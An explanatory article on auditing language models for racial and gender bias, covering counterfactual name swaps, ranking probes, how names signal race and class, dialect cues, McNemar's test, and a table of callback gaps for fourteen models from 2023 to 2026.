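# Bias Audits of Language Models: Ranking Probes and Counterfactual Swapping

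## What a bias audit of a language model measures

A bias audit of a language model is a planned test of whether the model's outputs differ by group (race, gender or some other shared trait) when nothing relevant differs. A language model is a program that produces text in reply to a written request, the prompt. Employers, lenders and hospitals have begun to try such models on decisions about people, and the courts have started to take an interest. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software virtually all Fortune 500 companies use, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) report in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

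Auditors mostly use two designs. In a counterfactual swap, the auditor submits a text twice, changing only the group signal, usually a name. In a ranking probe, the auditor asks the model many times to rank several candidates or groups, or, in the smallest case, to choose between two candidates.

### A difference that a cue causes

Researchers have used the word "bias" loosely. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found the phrase "racial bias" used for quite different things, including toxicity filters that score tweets in African-American English as more offensive and sentiment scores that change with the name in a sentence. Here, bias means a difference in a model's output that a group cue causes. A group cue is a detail that signals group membership: a name, a pronoun, a dialect or an explicit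 statement.

The word "causes" matters in that definition because a raw gap between groups may reflect real differences among the applicants rather than the model's response to race. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district from 1 to 5. Women were somewhat more likely than men to get the top rating, and Black and Hispanic applicants somewhat more likely than White ones, but White applicants came out ahead when the researchers counted everyone rated 4 or above. Comparisons like these produce the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group, which New York City's Local Law 144 requires in audits of hiring software. To isolate the effect of race and gender, the researchers rewrote each application under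 eight identities, four racial groups by two genders, so that any average difference between versions of the same application could only come from what they had changed.

Philosophers and computer scientists have a formal name for the principle underneath, individual fairness: people who are similar with respect to a task should get similar treatment. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, write it as

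D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

where x and x′ are two people, d is the distance between them on what matters for the task, M(x) is the model's distribution of outcomes for x, and D is the distance between two such distributions. In a swap the two applications agree on everything relevant, so d is zero and the model should produce the same distribution of outcomes for both. Group fairness is the looser requirement that some statistic, such as the selection rate, come out about equal across groups. A model can meet it on average while treating particular people differently because of their names.

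A changed answer does not by itself show that the model responded to the cue. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) switched the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9 per cent of the time. When they kept the gender the same and paraphrased one sentence, the answer changed 14.1 per cent of the time, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. An auditor who ran only the first test would have mistaken a general sensitivity to edits for sensitivity to gender. The same method did detect a gender bias with a clear direction in a task of guessing occupations from biographies. The method measures only sensitivity, and does not determine whether that sensitivity is wrong. A patient's sex is sometimes relevant to a diagnosis, whereas a name is not relevant to a hiring decision.

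*Bias in the Tails* (2026) distinguishes directional bias, a consistent advantage for one group, from symmetric instability, where the name changes the output but neither group gains overall. Suppose swapping the names changes the decision in ten out of a hundred pairs. If nine of the ten changes favour the White-sounding name, the model has a directional bias. If five changes favour each group, the group averages match, but ten applicants still got a result that depended on their name.

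### Unequal shares and unequal descriptions

A language model can cause allocational or representational harm. Allocational harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as loans or jobs, unfairly between groups. Representational harm, as *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) defines it, occurs when a text demeans people, stereotypes them or otherwise describes them unfairly because of their identity. Researchers have often cited allocational harm but measured representational harm instead. Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers and found that 30 gave unfair allocation as a motive, while four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

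One application can raise both issues. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) took 2,484 anonymised résumés and completed each one as a woman's and as a man's, with identical wording for work history, education and skills. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, acting as a recruiter, estimated a salary $899 higher on average for the male version. It also wrote short recommendations that described the female version with more adjectives of warmth and fewer of agency. The salary gap concerns allocation and the adjectives concern representation, so an auditor who looked at only one would have formed a different view of the model. The adjective result should be read with some caution, because the researchers had themselves put words such as "understanding" and "technical" into the two versions, and the recommendations largely repeated them.

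Auditors use swaps and ranking probes in hiring, lending and aid to measure bias in allocation, while much of the older testing measures bias in representation. Question-answering tests such as BBQ count how often a model's answers about people from different groups follow a stereotype. Pronoun-resolution tests check, for example, whether the model links "she" more readily to the nurse than to the doctor. Analyses of generated text compare the words a model uses about different groups, for example in reference letters or short portraits. A model that does well on any of these measures may still make biased decisions.

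### The field experiments on employers

Both the method and many of the names come from labour economics. Economists found hiring discrimination hard to measure with ordinary survey data because employers see things about applicants that researchers do not, so two workers who look alike in the data may have looked different to the employer. One remedy was to train pairs of actors, one White and one Black or Hispanic, and send them to real interviews. But no two actors match in every respect, and the actors knew the purpose of the study, which could have affected their behaviour.

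In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. Most advertisements received two stronger and two weaker résumés. Within each quality group, the researchers randomly gave one résumé a distinctively African-American name and the other a distinctively White name. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65 per cent of the time, compared with 6.45 per cent for those with African-American names, a difference of 3.2 percentage points, or 50 per cent more callbacks. The researchers estimated that a White name increased callbacks as much as eight additional years of experience did.

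Individual employers seldom visibly treated the two groups differently, which can't be seen from those totals. For 83 per cent of the advertisements, nobody got a callback. Employers favoured the White applicants in 8.4 per cent of cases and the African-American applicants in 3.5 per cent, and the whole finding comes from the difference between those two figures. The researchers also noted that they had measured callbacks, not job offers or wages, and that the effect was strictly that of a name's "racial soundingness". Some employers may not have noticed the name.

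Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran the experiment on a far larger scale. They sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies, up to eight per vacancy, in pairs with one distinctively Black and one distinctively White name. Black names lowered the chance of contact within 30 days by 2.1 percentage points, about 9 per cent of the contact rate for Black applicants. (Gao and colleagues set their models against a gap of 1.6 points from this experiment, which they describe as a within-employer figure; 2.1 is the headline estimate.)

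Because each company received hundreds of applications, the researchers could also compare companies. The worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was close to zero, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Similarly, when an auditor pools results from several language models, opposite preferences can cancel out and make the average look fair.

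### When the decision-maker is a model

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) was an early paper that applied the method to language models. It tested a language model on 70 kinds of decision, using test cases that a language model had written.

The most obvious advantage of auditing a model instead of employers is control. An employer who receives the same résumé under two names will notice, so the economists had to send different résumés to each job and rely on random assignment to balance the differences across thousands of them. Kline and colleagues even left a day or two between pairs to avoid detection. A model that receives each application in a separate request doesn't retain the previous one, so the auditor can send the same text twice, changing only the name. Gao and colleagues did this with 24,024 pairs for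 each of 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. Each model received nearly ten times as many applications as Bertrand and Mullainathan sent in their whole study.

Auditors can also easily repeat a request, and they need to, because the same request can return different answers. They usually set the model's "temperature", which controls how random its word choices are, to zero. This reduces the variation but does not always remove it.

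Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) point out in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that a field experiment samples hundreds of employers, while an audit of five models samples only five decision-makers, however many applications each model processes. An audit also does not show what any organisation does with a model's answers. Gaebler and colleagues, for example, used applications to a Texas district that, as far as they knew, did not use algorithms to evaluate applicants.

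A researcher auditing a real employer only sends in applications, because the employer already has a hiring process. With a model, the auditor also has to write the instructions. Gaebler and colleagues asked for a written summary and then several ratings, the last of them an overall hiring recommendation. Gao and colleagues told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer only yes or no. Vohra and Ravikiran asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision and an order of priority among four, using the same profiles for each task. They conclude that "An audit certifies the interface and wording it tests." Wording does not always matter much, though. When Gaebler and colleagues rephrased their prompt four ways for GPT-3.5, the size of the gaps changed only modestly. But published audits disagree even about which groups models favour, and differences in what the auditors asked for may be one reason.

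### One applicant, tested both ways

An auditor might invent a woman applying for a job as an accounts assistant. She has six years of bookkeeping experience at a building firm, a college certificate in accounting, and eight months out of work in 2023. The auditor writes her résumé once and leaves a blank for the name.

For a counterfactual swap, the auditor puts the name "Claire Sullivan" on a résumé and sends it to the model with the job advertisement and an instruction to say yes or no to a telephone interview. A separate request contains the same text under the name "Keisha Robinson". If the model returns yes for Claire and no for Keisha, the result is a discordant pair, meaning two versions with different decisions. One such pair proves little, because a second request under Claire's name might also have returned no. The auditor therefore repeats the swap on a thousand résumés, using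 many different names. Suppose the two versions get the same decision 900 times, only the White-named version advances 60 times, and only the Black-named version advances 40 times. The callback gap, the difference between the two groups in the share of applications the model would advance, is then (60 − 40) / 1,000, or 2 percentage points.

In a ranking probe, the auditor puts a bundle of four applications into one prompt and asks the model to rank them. The four can be the same résumé under four names, such as Claire Sullivan, Keisha Robinson, Marisol Ortega and Grace Nguyen. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), a test built on requests for financial aid, calls such a bundle transparent because only the group cue differs, so the content justifies only a tie. In a disguised bundle, the résumés differ too, so that no single prompt looks like a test. The auditor rotates the names across prompts until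 each group has had the strong résumés, the weak ones and every place in the list equally often. The auditor then counts how often each group's candidate comes first. If names made no difference and there were no ties, each group's top-pick share would be about 25 per cent.

A swap measures whether changing the name changes one person's result, while a ranking probe measures who comes first when candidates compete. The two can give different results. Suppose the model always scores the accounts résumé 82 out of 100 under Claire's name and 81 under Keisha's. An employer who interviews everyone above 70 will see both women, and a swap that records only whether each gets an interview will find no gap. An employer with a single interview to give will always see Claire. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, describe this as the gap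 between a prediction and a decision, since the outcome depends on how candidates' scores compare when places are scarce.

A model might also do the opposite, marking Keisha down when her application is the only one in the prompt but returning a tie when the prompt contains two identical résumés.

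## Names and other signals of group membership

Swaps and ranking probes both depend on the model reading "Keisha Robinson" as a Black woman's name and "Claire Sullivan" as a White woman's, and neither reading is certain. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) found that only 56 per cent of the children named Keisha in New York State birth records from 1994 to 2012 had Black mothers, compared with 80 per cent of those named Jamal.

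### How auditors build a list of names

Auditors usually start from records that list names together with race, such as birth certificates or voter files, and keep the first names that one group uses much more than the others. Census tables do the same job for surnames. These records don't show how readers will perceive a name, so the better studies add a survey. Gaddis chose 200 first names and asked 7,881 people online to write down the race or ethnicity, if any, that they associated with a set of them. Respondents perceived the Black first names as Black 75 per cent of the time when they saw no surname. A typically Black surname raised this to 82.5 per cent, and a typically White one lowered it to 66.5 per cent. Even with a Black surname, respondents perceived Bria and Jasmine as Black less than 65 per cent of the time, compared with more than 95 per cent for DaShawn and Tanisha. Of the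 89 name-based field experiments that Gaddis found, fewer than one in five had tested how people perceived the names.

*Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides a database that several auditors of language models now use. It gives the perceived race of 1,000 first names and 21 surnames, and ratings on 26 social and personal characteristics for 336 first names. Lukk took 40 full names from it for FairFund-Bench, five for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. Vohra and Ravikiran reused those names.

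Five names are a small sample of a group's names, no matter how many applications use them. If a model treats one of the five unusually badly, that name still accounts for a fifth of the group's result, and adding more résumés under the same names won't correct for it. Young and Matthews (2026) point out in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* that an auditor who uses a single name per group cannot tell the effect of that name from a group effect. Keita and colleagues avoided the problem by using between 670 and 1,452 full names per group, none of them on more than 12 résumés.

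### What else a name carries

The best-documented complication is that names signal social class as well as race. In New York, about 92 per cent of children named DaQuan had Black mothers, the same share as for Jabari. But 12.8 per cent of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 56.8 per cent of those who chose Jabari.

Readers infer both race and social class from names. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, ran five surveys with 11,530 respondents and 1,000 full names. On average, respondents assumed that people with White and Asian names had the most education and income, followed by people with Black names and then Hispanic ones. When one survey stated the person's education, respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with White names. A degree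 from a private Ivy League university narrowed the gap but did not close it. The class signal in a name may matter more in a short request for rent money, which may contain no other information about class, than in a résumé, which contains a lot of information about education and work.

An auditor could try to cancel out class by choosing names like Jabari, but that weakens the racial cue. Gaddis's respondents recognised 91.8 per cent of Black names as Black in the quarter with the least-educated mothers, but only 59.5 per cent in the quarter with the most-educated mothers.

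First names also go in and out of fashion, so they hint at age. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, a study of German résumés, by making every applicant 40 and drawing the first names from statistics for people born in 1985. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that people rate some of the names in their study as more foreign than others, which could affect any comparison of Hispanic or Asian applicants with White ones. Rare names raise a problem specific to language models, which process text in fragments called tokens. A rare name usually takes more tokens than a common one, and Keita and colleagues list token length among the things that can change a model's output for reasons unrelated to identity.

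### Four cues for the same group

Names are only one way to signal group membership. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the choice of cue matters, using 14.8 million prompts and three models, LLaMA-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In each prompt, a user asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether someone had broken the law, and the right answer never depended on race or gender. The researchers signalled a Black or White user with a note giving a first name, a note stating the user's race, or an earlier conversation with a real person from the group. For Black users only, they also used a fourth cue, translating the question into African-American English.

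They then calculated how far each cue moved the model's average answer to each prompt:

Δ(c, p) = ȳ(c, p) − ȳ(0, p)

where ȳ(c, p) is the average answer to prompt p with cue c, and ȳ(0, p) is the average answer to the same prompt without any cue. If two cues for Black users were interchangeable, their shifts would rise and fall together from prompt to prompt, and the correlation would be close to 1. Names and outright statements correlated at about 0.84, conversation histories and the other cues at about 0.7, and dialect and the other cues at only 0.49. Meanwhile, Black and White users signalled by the same kind of cue correlated at 0.98. The way a prompt signalled race changed the answers more than the race did.

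Three separate lists of names produced almost identical shifts, with correlations of about 0.99. Shifts for Black names and White names also correlated at about 0.99, so much of the agreement between lists may come from the effect of including any name in a prompt. Auditors therefore can't necessarily conclude that the choice of list doesn't matter.

Conclusions about bias also changed with the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions, with 95 per cent confidence intervals that did not overlap. The count was the same for gender. Names and conversation histories mostly gave ratios close to parity, so some of these reversals may involve small gaps. Still, an auditor using one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the gap 32.4 per cent of the time for race and 22.6 per cent for gender.

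One reason is that the models often did not identify the group. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it answered "Black" for 99.3 per cent of users whose prompts stated that they were Black. The figure was 8.6 to 35.6 per cent for users with Black names, depending on the list of names, and 9.7 per cent for users writing in dialect. A model's stated guess is only indirect evidence of what influences its answers. Cues also change the text in other ways. OLMo2 never guessed that a dialect user was Black, yet dialect produced larger gaps in its answers than in the other two models' answers, presumably because it was reacting to the wording.

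Tonneau and colleagues attached the cue to a person asking for advice, so their numbers do not transfer directly to job applicants. Young and Matthews attached it to the patient in a medical case, and expected names to reveal a bias that explicit labels would hide. They tested four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on six cases of acute pain, and detected no racial difference with either cue after correcting for the number of comparisons. For opioid prescriptions, however, their test could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

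### Dialect

Dialect differs most from the other cues, and it has produced some of the most consistent evidence of bias against Black people. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted a technique from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. They showed models tweets in African-American English and in Standard American English and asked for traits that described the author. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the models expressed fairly positive stereotypes when a prompt mentioned African Americans explicitly, but negative ones when only the dialect implied race. The gap was especially wide in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. The models also suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African-American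 English.

Those models are now several generations old, but the pattern has lasted. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) covers 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. All 19 rated text in African-American English as less professional in tone and its author as less educated and less hireable. The difference in hireability was statistically significant in 14 of them. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias is larger when models rate tweets in pairs with the same meaning than when they rate single tweets.

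The effect of dialect is harder to interpret than that of a name because dialect changes the text of the application itself. A low mark for professional tone could partly reflect a convention about formal writing, even though African-American English has consistent rules and nothing in its grammar makes it less professional. A lower hireability rating is harder to justify. Dialect does not always count against the user, since OLMo2 in the advice study gave the dialect versions more favourable answers on two tasks and less favourable ones on the third.

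### Résumés without names

Some employers remove names before screening applications. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the remaining details can still lead to bias. They added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women to 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore. The models identified ethnicity with F1 scores between 0.925 and 0.997 (F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1). They also tended to favour the versions that suggested Chinese and Caucasian men, although the qualifications were identical.

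Tan and colleagues concluded that languages revealed ethnicity, which would mean an employer could hide it by deleting that line as well. But they always removed languages last, so they did not test what the other details would reveal alone. Chen and Xiao (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Name* with 620 Australian résumés that all listed English as the only language and differed in a few sentences about community work, activities and interests. Nine open-weight models identified the intended group 75.7 per cent of the time on average. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but with the faintest cues their accuracy ranged from 8.6 to 69 per cent, depending on the model.

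Unlike the Singapore team, Chen and Xiao found no sign that the models acted on what they had inferred. Most models shortlisted every candidate, so the yes-or-no decisions were unlikely to reveal a gap. The scores are better evidence, and any common difference between minority and Anglo versions was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100. The studies may disagree because they used different countries, models and cues, or because Tan and colleagues deliberately gave their candidates small weaknesses so that scores could move in both directions.

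A model that writes résumés can also add its own cues. Leininger and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three sizes of Qwen 3 the same 30 job-seeker profiles under 40 German and Turkish names, and asked for résumés in German. The researchers then removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple statistical classifier could still tell the men's résumés from the women's, because the models used different words with the same meaning. It was much less successful at telling résumés written under Turkish names from those written under German ones.

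An auditor has to check the base text for other signals of group membership before swapping anything. If the résumé mentions a society for Black engineers, putting "Claire Sullivan" at the top gives the model conflicting cues about the applicant's race.

### Several cues on one résumé

The $899 salary gap that Keita and colleagues measured in GPT-4o-mini came from several cues at once. They made twelve versions of each résumé, one for each combination of six racial or ethnic groups and two genders, for 29,808 applications in all. Each version had a name with a title such as "Mr." or "Mrs.", pronouns, a clause about memberships and sometimes languages, and a few stereotypically male or female descriptive phrases. Five models estimated a salary for every version twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior human-resources expert. The average estimate was higher for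 the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent.

To find out which cues mattered, the researchers took 300 résumés in White and Black versions and crossed the two kinds of gender cue, for example by putting a man's name above the female-coded phrases. They tested only four of the models because OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5. The table shows how much each male cue raised the salary estimate, as a percentage of the average estimate for the original female versions. Effects marked "n.s." are those the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

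| Model | Recruiter: name, title and pronouns | Recruiter: descriptive phrases | Senior expert: name, title and pronouns | Senior expert: descriptive phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 (n.s.) | +1.03 | −0.19 (n.s.) | +1.49 |
| DeepSeek | +1.47 | +1.03 | +0.45 (n.s.) | +1.51 |
| Llama | +1.33 | +2.34 | +1.99 | +1.68 |
| Mistral | +1.19 | +2.48 | +0.47 (n.s.) | +2.85 |

The phrases seem to account for GPT-4o-mini's gap, so an auditor who had changed only the name, title and pronouns would probably have found none. It is debatable whether the phrases should count as a gender cue. People describe women and men in different terms in real references, but an employer might reasonably pay more for a "business leader".

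Racial differences were less consistent. When the models acted as recruiters, 19 of the 30 racial comparisons were significant for GPT-3.5 and none were for Llama. In a check on 504 applications, four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time but the White versions only 8 per cent of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. A gap between Black and White versions is therefore closer to a gap between a Black applicant and an applicant of no stated race. The membership clauses also differed between versions, so the design cannot separate the effect of race from the effect of what those clauses said.

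### Is a name effect a race effect?

Critics of name-based audits can object that the measured gaps, even if accurate, show a reaction to names rather than to race. A model that gives DaQuan a lower score may be responding to the name's association with poverty or to an unusual string of letters. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged a version of this problem in their own experiment, and surveys by Gaddis and by Crabtree and colleagues support the concern.

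Some evidence counts against the strongest version of the objection, that only the letters of the name matter. Tonneau and colleagues compared the race they had signalled with the race the model guessed. In seven of the nine combinations of model and task, the guess predicted the answer and had a larger effect than the signal. GPT-5.2, for example, recommended asking for $1,239 more when it guessed that the user was Black rather than White. If only the letters mattered, the guess should have added little. This is a correlation, however, and the guess could itself depend on associations with class.

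The more practical reply is that employers and models process real applications with names on them. If a screening model rejects Lakisha Washington and accepts the same résumé from Emily Walsh, Washington loses the interview whether the model associated her name with race, class or both. Crabtree and colleagues also describe the argument that the class signal may be a "feature, not a bug". If people discriminate against Black applicants partly because they assume those applicants are poor, an auditor who holds perceived class constant removes part of the discrimination from the measurement. Crabtree and colleagues do not treat this as settled, and they advise deciding first whether the audit concerns race and class together or race alone, then choosing and pretesting the names accordingly.

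The practical reply seems right for an employer checking a screening tool, since the tool will process names with all their associations. The reply gives much less support to claims about a whole group. Only 18.9 per cent of the Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 received a name that Black mothers chose more often than White mothers did. Many of the others had names such as Joshua, Ashley or Anthony. A swap between Emily and Lakisha provides little evidence about how a model would treat people with those names if something else in the application indicated their race.

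## How counterfactual swapping works

For a counterfactual swap, an auditor needs a list of names and a text to put them in. Gao and colleagues generated four applicant profiles for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States. Each profile had a school, a degree, a grade average and earlier jobs that fitted the region and industry. They gave the model each profile twice, once under a Black name and once under a White one, which made 24,024 pairs.

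Gaebler and colleagues started from real applications, each with a résumé and a transcript of a recorded interview. Details in a real application can contradict the new name, so they removed titles, pronouns, colleges and any mention of a husband, a wife or an ethnic background. They then gave every applicant a degree from one of three similar Texas universities, picked at random, and one of twenty names for the assigned group. To check that the applications conveyed the new identity, the researchers asked the models for each applicant's race and gender, and the answers usually matched the assigned group more than 90 per cent of the time.

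Each version goes to the model in a separate request, partly because a model may refuse to compare versions shown together. In *Computer says 'no'*, Lippens (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a Dutch and a Black American profile together and told it to evaluate them on their ethnic difference, and the model refused. It returned a score every time when given one profile per request.

Next, the auditor has to turn each reply into a number or a decision, and some replies contain neither. In *Supplemental Material for “Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities”*, which accompanies a later version of their audit, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues report that Mixtral 8x7B gave no usable rating for 25.7 per cent of applications. This share was 6.3 percentage points higher for Asian applicants than for White applicants. An auditor who drops such replies may create or hide a gap between groups.

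Finally, the auditor subtracts one answer from the other within each pair and averages the differences. Subtracting within pairs removes the differences in quality between résumés, which are usually much larger than the effect of a name. For example, if one résumé scores 90 and another scores 40, but each scores one point lower under the second name, the difference is one point in both pairs.

### What each kind of answer can detect

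A yes-or-no answer is the closest to what an employer does with an application, but a name can change the answer only when the decision was already close. An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) show how much this matters in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*. They asked five models to write an email telling a named applicant the result of an application. The prompt didn't specify the result, so the model had to choose. They used 300 first names and 820 prompt versions. A simple classifier with no access to the names sorted more than two million emails into acceptances and rejections.

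Some prompts included a sentence describing the applicant as highly qualified, somewhat qualified or not qualified. Mistral 7B accepted between 98.2 and 99.0 per cent of the highly qualified applicants in every group, and about 0.3 per cent of the unqualified ones. Among the somewhat qualified, it accepted 52.8 per cent of White men and 42.9 per cent of White women. An auditor who tested only highly qualified applicants would have missed this gap of almost ten percentage points.

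One way round the problem is to record how close the model came to the other answer. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and Tamkin and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, read off the probability p that Anthropic's Claude 2.0 gave to "yes". They then converted it to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

On the log-odds scale, a shift of 1.0 raises a probability of 50 per cent to 73 per cent, but one of 95 per cent only to 98 per cent. The two changes count equally, so a model that approves almost everyone can still show a measurable preference. But a large shift in log-odds may not change any decisions, since a model normally answers yes at both 95 and 98 per cent. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities as well as its text.

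Ratings are often coarser than their scale suggests. Lippens had GPT-3.5 score applicants from 1 to 100 on how likely it would be to invite them to interview, using 1,920 Belgian vacancies with 18 versions of a CV for each. Two-thirds of the 34,560 scores were either 50 or 70. When scores cluster like this, an average loss of one point could mean that one applicant in twenty drops from 70 to 50, rather than that everyone loses a point. That drop would matter a great deal to the applicant if the employer's cut-off were 60.

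With enough ratings, an auditor can detect differences that decisions would miss. In the Texas audit, the models' ratings of the same applicant varied by around half a point on the five-point scale from one request to the next, but Gaebler and colleagues calculated that their sample could detect an average difference of a tenth of a point. When they turned the ratings into hiring decisions, the gaps were a few percentage points, and were largest when only the top rating counted as a hire.

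In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) asked for sums of money, which can take almost any value and have no nearby upper limit, partly because they suspected that yes-or-no answers had been too coarse to reveal bias in an earlier audit. They wrote 42 prompts in which a user asks for advice about a named person. Some asked how much to offer that person for a bicycle or as a starting salary. Others asked for the person's chance of winning a chess match or an election, or for an athlete's place in a ranking. They sent each prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4 100 times with each of 40 names, collecting 168,000 answers.

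When the prompt contained nothing about the bicycle, GPT-4 suggested an average opening offer of $154 to a seller with a White name and $74 to one with a Black name. Asking for a dollar amount measures this gap more directly than a yes-or-no question would. The gap's practical meaning is less clear, because people don't price a bicycle from the seller's name alone. All the Black names had the surname Washington and all the White names had the surname Becker, so the audit can't separate a reaction to race from a reaction to those two surnames.

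### Why only discordant pairs count

With yes-or-no answers, every pair ends in one of four ways. Let a be the number of pairs in which both versions get a yes, b the number in which only the White-named version does, c the number in which only the Black-named version does, and n the total. The remaining pairs get two noes. The callback gap is then

gap = (a + b)/n − (a + c)/n = (b − c)/n

Pairs with two yeses add the same amount to both groups, and pairs with two noes add nothing to either, so only the discordant pairs, b and c, affect the difference.

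For GPT-3.5-turbo, Gao and colleagues counted 953 pairs in which only the White name got a yes and 443 in which only the Black name did. The other 22,628 pairs agreed. The gap is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

in favour of White names.

The psychologist's test for whether such a split could be chance, McNemar's test, uses the same two counts. If the model had no preference for either group, each discordant pair would be like the toss of a fair coin. Out of 1,396 tosses, White names should win about 698, give or take 19 or so. They won 953, which is more than 13 times that margin above the expected number. McNemar's statistic expresses the same comparison as a single figure:

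χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

The 1 in the numerator is a small correction for counts being whole numbers. A model with no preference would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty, so chance is very unlikely to explain a value of 186. The test treats the pairs as independent, even though each job advertisement appears in four of them. Gao and colleagues found that allowing for this changed none of their main conclusions.

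The same two counts help to separate directional bias from instability that favours neither group. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to the two names in 2,803 pairs, twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo. Those pairs split 1,382 to 1,421, so the statistic is about 0.5 and there is no detectable preference. Google's Gemma-4-31B gave different answers in only 547 pairs, but these split 193 to 354 in favour of Black names, and the statistic is about 47. An audit that reported only how often the answer changed would have ranked GPT-oss-120b as the worse of the two, although some of its changed answers may only reflect randomness.

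### Fourteen models from 2023 to 2026

Gao and colleagues gave all 14 models the same instruction and profiles. In the table, a positive gap means a model favoured White names, and a negative gap means it favoured Black names.

| Model | Release | Share of yes answers | Only White name gets yes | Only Black name gets yes | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) |
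| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 (−0.73 to 0.02) |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | 52% | 428 | 467 | −0.16 (−0.40 to 0.07) |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 (−0.73 to −0.01) |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 (−0.61 to 0.27) |
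| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 46% | 404 | 571 | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | 58% | 786 | 881 | −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.07) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) |
| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) |
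| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) |

(Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later. The correction does not affect the pattern.)

None of the 13 models from 2024 onwards favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap, although two of the nine results, for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, are not statistically significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The researchers tested 13 of the 14 models for gender bias. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, ten models favoured women, and two showed no gap. Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest gap, favouring women by 5.80 points.

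The evidence that later models differ from GPT-3.5-turbo is strong because the researchers held everything else constant, but the evidence for a change between generations is weaker because only one model represents 2023. GPT-3.5-turbo was also unusually lenient, returning yes for 91 per cent of profiles. Its gap of about two points is the difference between rejecting roughly 8 per cent of White-named applicants and 10 per cent of Black-named ones.

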